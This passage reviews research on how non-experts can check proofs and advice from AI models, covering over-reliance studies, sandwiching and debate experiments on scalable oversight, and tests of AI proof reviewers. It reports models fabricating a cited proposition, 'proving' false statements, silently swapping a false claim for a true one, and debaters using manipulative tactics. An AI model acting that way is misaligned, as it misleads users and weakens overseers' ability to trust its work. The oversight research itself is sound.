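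The mathematicians also disagreed with one another about some of these short arguments. In a follow-up study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis and other colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians one argument from undergraduate calculus. About 27% called it valid and the rest invalid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The researchers concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. One expert's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, particularly when the dispute is about how much detail a proof needs.

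AI-written proofs cause similar disagreements. *GTBench* (2026), a test of language models on graph theory, the mathematics of networks, reports agreement scores of 0.57 and 0.52 for two of its human experts. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both graders passed half of the proofs, these scores would mean they agreed on a little over three-quarters of them.

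Experts often object to what such proofs leave out. Graders for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, marked answers down for circular reasoning and unstated assumptions. In one problem, the result depends on a network being connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of points. Several proofs didn't state this condition, and an expert gave them half marks. A non-expert might find no false sentence in such a proof.

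Expert graders can also defer to AI, and *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) took precautions against this. Its judges marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect, and after several hundred proofs they began receiving summaries written by a language model. To check whether the summaries swayed the judges, the study compared how often the judges agreed with that model before and after the change. It also withheld the summaries in experiments where a model had helped select the proofs.

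In the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, education researcher Andreas Stylianides says that students can't assume a proof from ChatGPT is valid, as they can with one from a reputable textbook. Reading a textbook proof mostly means working out why a correct argument works. Someone who reads a chatbot's proof the same way may invent a justification for a step that has none.

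### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce deference is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 participants. People either committed to a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for the suggestion, or had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, though they may need the help least.

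People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. The dermatologists had all recorded an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still gave up a correct one in 17 of 48 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used a language model for either a first or a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement showed a clear advantage over the model alone.

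Writing down an answer also leaves a record of any disagreement with the advice, so the user knows there is something to resolve, even if they don't resist the advice. Without that record, a user who reads a persuasive answer may later believe they had thought the same all along.

### When explanations help

Asking a chatbot to explain itself can make its wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the harm.

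Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answers, right or wrong, when its citations seemed to support them. When at least one source seemed to support a correct answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% when none did. When a source seemed to support an incorrect answer, physicians who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when none did.

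The physicians had good reason to rely on the citations. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in the sources and 65.8% otherwise. But when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians found it very hard to resist. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, so some physicians may have seen support in a source because they already found the answer convincing. The results for wrong answers also rest on small numbers. Still, these were specialists reading sources in their own field, and a lay reader would probably find it harder to tell whether a source supports a claim.

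*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes conditions in which explanations do help. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a right answer. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A suggested route through a large maze is worth checking if following it takes a few seconds, but many people will accept the answer if checking takes as long as solving the maze.

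*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. The results with citations fit this argument. A citation makes it easy to check that a source exists and mentions the topic, but checking that the source justifies the answer may still take a lot of work.

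Their conclusion also suggests why money helped in the mazes but not with the emissions tables. Anyone paid to try harder can trace a path, but more effort does little for someone who doesn't understand which emissions a definition covers. The size of the bonus could also explain the difference, since Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers only a chance of 75 pence, which went to the most accurate tenth.

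Another proposal is the "reliance drill", mentioned by Bengio and colleagues, in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. A small group could do this by having one member insert an error into a chatbot's analysis before another reviews it. If the reviewer misses the error, their approval of the next analysis is weak evidence that it is correct. Catching the error shows only that they can catch errors of that kind, and the emissions experiment suggests that success in spotting wrong digits could be a misleading guide to how well they spot other errors.

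### Starting without an answer

A non-expert who gets a theorem from a chatbot usually has no earlier judgment about it. Counting how often people reverse their judgments therefore misses the main danger, which is that the user accepts a wrong answer after having none. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also helps little if the user could only guess.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

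The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. A plausible explanation is that people can tell when to overrule the AI if they know the subject, but otherwise overrule it at the wrong moments. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports a similar conclusion from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

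The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from 2020 to 2023, and today's models are much stronger, so a non-expert is now more likely to be in the position of the people reading hotel reviews. If so, reading a chatbot's proof and deciding by feel whether to accept it could make the final verdict less accurate than the chatbot's own. But even if the chatbot is a better judge than the user, it may still be wrong too often for the user to simply accept its proof.

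Parts of the remedies still apply. A user who can't guess whether a theorem is true can often work out one small case by hand before seeing the chatbot's answer for that case. For example, a user given a formula for the number of ways to seat guests at a round table can count the seatings for three guests. No experiment has directly tested this habit with non-experts checking theorems, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments with easier tasks.

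The work on mazes suggests asking the chatbot for a certificate, such as a pair of factors, rather than an explanation. For a citation, the equivalent is the exact passage and the claim it is meant to support. If the chatbot can't supply anything like this, the user should not accept a longer explanation instead.

A user reading a proof can copy the mathematicians' habit of asking why each line follows from the previous one. Alcock and Weber's students could answer once someone pointed to the right step, because they had taken a course in the subject. A complete outsider often can't, and a chatbot will readily supply a reason for any step. The outsider can still list the steps they couldn't justify and ask a specialist about those, which is better than asking "is this right?".

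Even a complete outsider may know more than the model about what the problem was supposed to be. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot to use till records to find out whether rain reduces sales. The chatbot treats days with no entry as days with no sales, but the owner knows that the shop was closed on those days. The owner can see that the result is wrong without understanding the regression, and no statistician could have seen it from the numbers alone.

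## Experiments in which non-experts oversee a stronger model

The shop owner could catch the chatbot's mistake by using information the chatbot lacked. Many users have no such advantage, and researchers study their situation with a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists, who then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would then grade it.

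Most experiments simplify the original design by using questions with known answers, so that nobody has to grade the answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) stays closer to the original. In it, people with little knowledge of software work with a model to specify a program they want, and an expert who took no part evaluates the result.

### An early hopeful result

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired ten people and let them chat with an Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions with four options. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other five answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

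| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model beat its best score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. The figures for people cover only eight participants, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task who had beaten the model without help. Unlike someone with a new theorem, participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked.

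The participants may have reached their exam score without checking the model's answers. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57%. If that person instead copied the model on every question they couldn't answer, and the model was right on 57% of those, their score would rise to just over 75%, which is almost exactly what the participants achieved.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected something similar and reanalysed Bowman's data. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Hard questions probably prompt more messages, so these figures don't show that questioning the model was harmful. But they fit the idea that people did well by answering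 what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn things that previously only the people knew.

The story questions showed no such pattern. On these questions, participants could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the text, so they may have done some real checking.

### Questions that people could rarely answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The researchers gave each person three questions that GPT-3.5 had already answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They answered alone, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then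 answered again. Their instructions included tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended.

People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's original answers would have given 75%. People answered correctly 72 of the 192 times the model's original answer was wrong. The overall score implies that they also answered incorrectly about 100 times when it was right, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

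The researchers read the 72 conversations to see what had gone well. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. The remaining 12 were mostly luck or slips.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned test. In a follow-up analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. This made their final probability estimates slightly worse than the other group's, because the model was right three times out of four and confidently deferring to it usually gave a better estimate.

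Study 2 gave people more time, better pay and access to the internet. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. Each question had three stages:

1. The participant gave a probability for each answer.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which reached the right conclusion 75% of the time, and revised the probabilities.
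3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list didn't help, since people who had it scored 73% and the others scored 74%. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

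The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people's confidence rose whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong legal answer might cite nine real rules and misapply one, so a reader who looks up the rules will confirm nearly all of it. A chatbot's proof can mislead in the same way if it combines several real theorems with one wrong step.

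Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to about 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. The scores of people who had seen the answer clustered tightly around GPT-4's 75%, which suggests that many of them mostly followed it. The comparison is rough because only ten people worked without the answer and the researchers did not assign them at random.

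These models are now old, and a current model would get more of these questions right, so people would find it even harder to be more accurate than if they just copied its answers. It would probably also contradict itself less often when wrong.

### One adviser or two

In theory, debate helps a weak judge because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. Experimenters usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions.

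In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advisers, most of them student debaters, had the full story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, two advisers defended opposite answers. In a consultancy, one adviser defended an answer the researchers assigned, which was wrong half the time.

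Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In over half of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a third of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing which side they favored, before anyone could reply.

When GPT-4 played the advisers, debate had no advantage (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges did better when it argued for the wrong side than when it argued for the right one. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others in which this weakness no longer protected judges. As the consultant model got stronger, judges agreed with it more and became less accurate.

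*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates between stronger models made judges more accurate in Khan's 2024 study, but the debaters in that study had a text that the judge could not see. In a second 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and others used weak models as judges and found that debate without such a text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In a third, Samuel Arnesen and others trained models to win debates, which made the judges more accurate. The toughest alternative they compared with debate was *double consultancy*, in which the judge gets a separate argument for each side and neither adviser answers the other.

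### Why it matters who picks the side

People have little reason to trust an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, a term from a 2024 post by Fabien Roger, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to asking a chatbot a question, and it can change whether consultancy or debate works better.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 60% of the sessions where a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right in about 88% of the sessions where the consultant defended the right answer. If the consultant had chosen which answer to defend and been right 90% of the time, and the judges had behaved in the same way, they would have been right in 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, of sessions. That is slightly better than in the debates, but a judge who always accepted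 the consultant's answer would have been right in 90%.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people using debate or any similar method did better than people consulting a leading modern model that chose its own answer. Kenton's study made this comparison with weak models as judges in place of people. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but the judges did better with debate when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer.

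The right comparison depends on how often the adviser is wrong about the kind of claim being checked. Open consultancy is the closer match for a textbook question. The experiments with an assigned side are a better guide for a theory developed over weeks of flattery from an AI, because such theories are very rarely correct, and even those experiments may be too optimistic.

Models can also argue less persuasively when assigned a side they don't believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found. If a user asks a model to argue both sides and one case is weak, that may only show which answer the model already favours.

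### Newer models and lay judges

Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among people who read a debate between AI systems, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among people who consulted a single adviser assigned to one side.

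Carro and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and subjects that most people know little about, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no secret text. The experiment had five versions, for which 507 people were recruited. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy version, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

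The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started nearly nine points below the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people in each version. The result supports debate over a one-sided adviser, but a judge who is right 58% of the time on two-option questions is still a poor check on a theorem.

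Two other findings are more encouraging. Across the debate and group-discussion versions, 61% of individual verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74% among people who were at least 75% confident. Combining verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further, so a user who can ask three friends should probably collect their verdicts separately.

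The same debates helped model judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance. Debate may not be the best format for model judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two different models work through their disagreement together, and weaker models judging the result were more accurate than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

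Presentation can also sway the verdict in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative tactic, such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was being manipulative. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

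Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference. The study used only four stories and fixed the order within each, so it compared one pair of stories with another pair that may have been harder.

People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been more careful readers to begin with. Still, it makes sense to compare the evidence on each side and ignore how well each side presents its case.

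### Critics instead of opponents

A critic has a simpler task than a debate opponent because it looks for flaws without having to defend another answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by William Saunders and others in 2022 and by Nat McAleese and others in 2024, in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist.

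A non-expert therefore needs a way to tell real objections from invented ones, and breaking an argument into small steps may not be enough. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment, also led by Saunders, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

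The most useful objections come with a way for the user to confirm them, such as a counterexample they can compute. Users shouldn't count an objection for or against a proof if they can't settle it themselves, such as a claim that the proof "needs a compactness argument in the third step", until a specialist has answered it.

### What a lone user can copy

Most people checking a result have one chatbot and no opposing expert, a situation Zhang and colleagues liken to consultancy. People in this situation can still use several tactics from these experiments, though few of the tactics have a measured effect.

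**Asking for the strongest case on each side** has the best support, but the overall gain in Study 1 was only four points and may have been due to chance. The benefit was clearer on questions the model had got wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier experiment with 80 crowdworkers, found a similar pattern. People relied too much on a model's explanation when it was wrong. Giving them explanations for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than people using a search engine.

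Here too, the user should keep their own preference out of the request. A flaw in one side's argument doesn't prove the other side right, since both arguments can be bad. It also helps if the user lets each side reply at least once and asks for another reply after changing their mind, because many of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from stopping too early.

Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier mistakes, and resetting the conversation removes those mistakes from the model's context. Bowman's participants reset the chat about twice per exam question and thought it helped. One tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset after each one. In Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis, people who had reset at least once were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly, but they may have reset mainly when a question was hard.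 None of these experiments assigned resets at random, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but a reset takes almost no effort.

**Hunting for contradictions.** The 40 successful conversations in Study 1 show that looking for contradictions can work, but not how often it backfires, because the researchers did not analyse the 100 or so cases in which people went wrong even though the model had been right. Some of those people may also have found a contradiction and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A contradiction shows that at least one of the model's statements is false, but the false one may be a side remark unrelated to the main claim.

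Zhang and colleagues also point out that each extra check in a long review gives the user another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, as well as to catch a false one. If a user wrongly sees a flaw in 5% of sound steps, and the errors are independent, a correct proof has only a 36% chance of passing 20 such checks (0.95²⁰). A user who finds an apparent contradiction should therefore recheck it before rejecting the whole result.

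Consistent answers are even harder to interpret, because a model that has learned the same mistake from many sources will repeat it after every reset. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions will fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other, or one that is deliberately deceptive.

Bowman's participants found it useful to ask for definitions and specific facts before asking for the answer, and one wrote that this kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". Study 2 gives some indirect support, since people who read GPT-4's answer first then found reassurance in their research whether or not the answer was right. A user checking a claimed theorem could look up the definitions and known special cases before opening the proof. They could then test the proof against a few facts that didn't come from the chatbot that wrote it.

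## Tests of AI models as reviewers

For most non-experts, the easiest reviewer to find is a second AI model. Eggsyntax's prompt relies on one. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto had ChatGPT recheck its own proofs until it approved them. In 2026, several teams measured how often AI reviewers accept invalid results and reject valid ones, mostly by testing them on mathematical proofs.

### What an approval is worth

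Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a reviewer when valid results are rare. If 1% of claims are valid, a reviewer that rejects everything is 99% accurate but never finds a valid one.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat the two errors differently. A false rejection can throw away a rare discovery, while a false pass costs an expert some reading time. They therefore set a low limit on false rejections and try to reject as many invalid results as possible within it. The cost is the number of approved results that an expert has to read for each valid one among them:

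1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

Here p is the base rate. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid results that the reviewer rejects, so 1 − TNR is its false-pass rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid results that the reviewer rejects, which is its false-rejection rate. The 1 at the start is the valid result, and the fraction is the number of invalid results that pass with it.

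Nie and colleagues tested reviewers on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level problems, of which 35 were valid. The reviewing model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. In the simplest method, voting, the model judges the whole solution 16 times, and the solution fails if enough of the verdicts are negative. Their own method, OSVerify, searches for specific errors. With false rejections held to 5%, the formula gives these costs:

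| Reviewer | Invalid results rejected | Results to read per valid one, if 1% are valid | The same, if half are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 2 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 68 | 1.7 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 45 | 1.4 |
| OSVerify after extra training | 62.3% | 40 | 1.4 |

OSVerify cuts an expert's reading by more than half, but it is much less useful to someone who has no expert to ask. If one in 45 approved results is valid, approval raises the chance that a claim is right from 1% to just over 2%. The reviewer would have to reject about 99% of invalid results for an approved result to be as likely right as wrong.

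Nie and colleagues chose weak models on purpose, because they wanted to imitate a reviewer facing a problem beyond its ability, and the strongest models might have solved the problems. These rates therefore don't predict how the best current models would perform. But even a strong model may face a problem beyond its ability when someone asks it to review a claim at the edge of a field.

The test also slightly favoured the methods, because each method's cut-off was set using the same solutions on which it was then scored. With 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection. In a separate test on competition problems, Nie and colleagues set the cut-off beforehand using other solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting, with a cut-off meant to meet the same limit, rejected none of the solutions.

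### Naming an error before judging it

OSVerify rests on the idea that searching a proof for whatever might be wrong is harder than judging one specific objection. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is too small to be worth splitting.
2. A proposer examines the whole solution and then each part, with the full text always in view. It lists specific errors and explains how each one could invalidate the solution.
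3. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and judges whether it is unreal, real but minor, or real and fatal. It repeats each judgment 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "fatal" votes that any single error receives. If the score reaches the cut-off, OSVerify rejects the solution.

The proposer can raise some false alarms because the validator is meant to filter them out. The extra training listed in the table taught the validator to tell fatal errors from harmless ones.

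Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment using AUROC, which measures how well a reviewer separates valid from invalid items. It is the chance that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen invalid item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 on named errors.

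That comparison probably overstates the gain. People labelled the whole solutions as valid or invalid, but another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which of the named errors were fatal. Part of the higher score may therefore reflect agreement between two models. The 0.90 also doesn't measure the search for errors, and a validator can't judge an error the search misses. The rise from 35.9% to 58.0% in the table is better evidence because it covers both steps and uses the human labels.

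A user can imitate the method by hand. The user first asks a model to list possible errors in each part of a proof. For each one that looks serious, the user opens a new session, supplies the full proof and that one objection, and asks whether the objection is correct and whether the proof still holds despite it. This takes longer than asking for a verdict on the whole proof, but any objection the model confirms is specific enough to show to a specialist.

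### Eleven papers, each with a mistake

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with frontier commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In each one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The mistakes were serious enough to need correcting, but the papers' main conclusions held after revision.

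So a user who treated every confirmed mistake as a refutation would have discarded 11 results that were essentially right. The same could happen with papers written by people, since OSVerify also found mistakes in work published by leading mathematical journals. How serious a confirmed error is depends on what relies on it. A false lemma that supports only a side remark doesn't affect the theorem, but if the whole argument relies on the lemma, the author needs another way to prove the theorem, and a non-expert usually can't tell whether one exists.

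### First Proof

The problems in FirstProof-Eval come from *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, these mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research to test AI systems, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI's chief scientist soon said that six of the company's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, and that most submissions from all participants looked like "very convincing nonsense".

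One of the six was the attempt at problem 2. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought this attempt was probably right, but concluded within a week that it was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff had passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, partly for verification, and for some problems had picked the best of several attempts. Whichever of these checks they applied to problem 2 had not led them to reject the attempt.

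*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second batch, for which the organisers ran the grading themselves. They tested four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited about 30 specialists as referees. At least two referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen solutions passed as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. With a base rate near 44%, a solution approved by even a mediocre reviewer would be more likely right than wrong. But this base rate applies only to precise questions that specialists had already answered.

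Two of the rejected proofs, both by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, show that some errors are much harder for a reviewer to find than others. In its proof for problem 4, the model quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the man who set the problem. The proposition contains no such statement, so a non-expert had a fair chance of catching the error by opening the paper. The proof for problem 5 cited a real result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. This error invalidated the proof, and the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate it.

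The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that lacked the claimed result. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can still look for this pattern, for example by asking an AI model in a new session which step of the proof is hardest, without mentioning any concern, and then checking how much of the proof is spent on that step.

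### Stricter reviewers and what they reject

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-writing system designed to guard against failures of this kind. Its prover must mark every original, difficult step and spell it out in full. A separate verifier then compares the statement proved with the original problem, word by word, because models sometimes change the problem to make it easier. The verifier also looks up every cited source to check that it contains the exact result. It goes through the logic line by line only if the proof passes these and a few other checks.

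Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects they believed were unsolved, and QED solved five. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts accepted all 17. Much like Price's loop, QED keeps trying until its verifier accepts a proof, so the verifier had many chances to accept a bad one.

Finding no errors in 17 accepted proofs is encouraging, but the sample is small. If as many as 16% of accepted proofs were wrong in the long run, 17 in a row without an error would still occur about one time in 20. The verifier also rejected 197 candidates. If nearly all of them were invalid, it correctly rejected almost 200 bad proofs, which is far better than the rates for gpt-oss-120b. But An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 were valid, and a verifier that approved only the most obviously correct proofs would also accept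 no invalid ones.

A smaller test shows that strict review can leave valid proofs unverified. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gave an AI reviewer 21 First Proof solutions, of which experts had already judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. When the reviewer assessed each proof as a whole, it caught eight of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed contained false mathematics that looked rigorous, on topics where the model's knowledge was weak. Sun then made the reviewer expand every step in detail and account for each fact used. It caught all 10 invalid proofs this way, but failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones.

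In one of those three, the proof relied on an unstated convention among specialists in that area that the groups they study are "linear", roughly meaning that matrices can represent them. The AI reviewer missed this convention and would not add the assumption, so it could not complete the argument. A non-expert would have missed it too and might have dropped a correct proof. When a strict reviewer stops at a missing assumption, a good next step is to ask a specialist whether the field normally makes it.

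### When the answer key is wrong

Reference solutions written by experts can contain errors too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and computing tools, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the team went back to the physicists, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case.

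Errors in the experts' answers had caused false rejections, and people found them by rechecking answers where the expert and the model disagreed. This procedure would miss any error that the expert and the model shared. The score of 49 was therefore measured against a corrected answer key that may still contain shared errors.

The physicists had also chosen answers that were hard to guess, such as a number with several digits. Agreement on such a number is much stronger evidence than agreement that a proof "looks correct". If a claim leads to a number, a user can give the problem, without the expected answer, to two models separately and compare their results. A match is then very unlikely to come from luck or from a model's tendency to agree with the user, but both models could still have made the same mistake.

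### Approving false theorems

A reviewer should be most cautious about claims it can't settle, but *BrokenMath* suggests that some models are less cautious about them. The paper used competition problems that each had a true version and a false one. On the proof problems, GPT-5 produced "proofs" of 21.5% of the false statements when it had solved the true version and 47.7% when it had not.

The study describes the gap as substantial for all models, but for gpt-oss-120b the two rates were almost the same, at 42.4% and 43.2%. Another limitation is that an AI judge did the grading. Still, GPT-5's result is a warning for anyone with a hard problem, because the model's reassurance was least reliable on the problems it could not solve.

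Models can also approve a false claim by replacing it with a true one without saying so. *FaithformBench* (2026) collects cases in which a model had to translate a false mathematical step into Lean and wrote a different, true statement instead. One was 330 − 10 = 330 − 10, which Lean correctly accepted but which had nothing to do with the original step. A reviewer writing in ordinary prose can do the same by silently correcting a claim and then praising the corrected version. To guard against this, a user can carry out a manual version of QED's word-by-word check by asking the reviewer to state exactly what the proof establishes, including every assumption, and comparing that statement with the original claim.

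### How independent is a second model?

Allan Brooks's last exchange with Gemini suggests that starting a fresh session is worth the small effort. But a new session has the same knowledge gaps, and asking again does little to fill them. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes from 16 to 64 on FirstProof-Eval, the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b caught at the 5% limit stayed at 35.6%.

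Another rule in the study passed a solution if at least one of 16 judgments was positive. This is like repeating the check in new sessions until one gives a positive result. About 70% of the invalid solutions passed.

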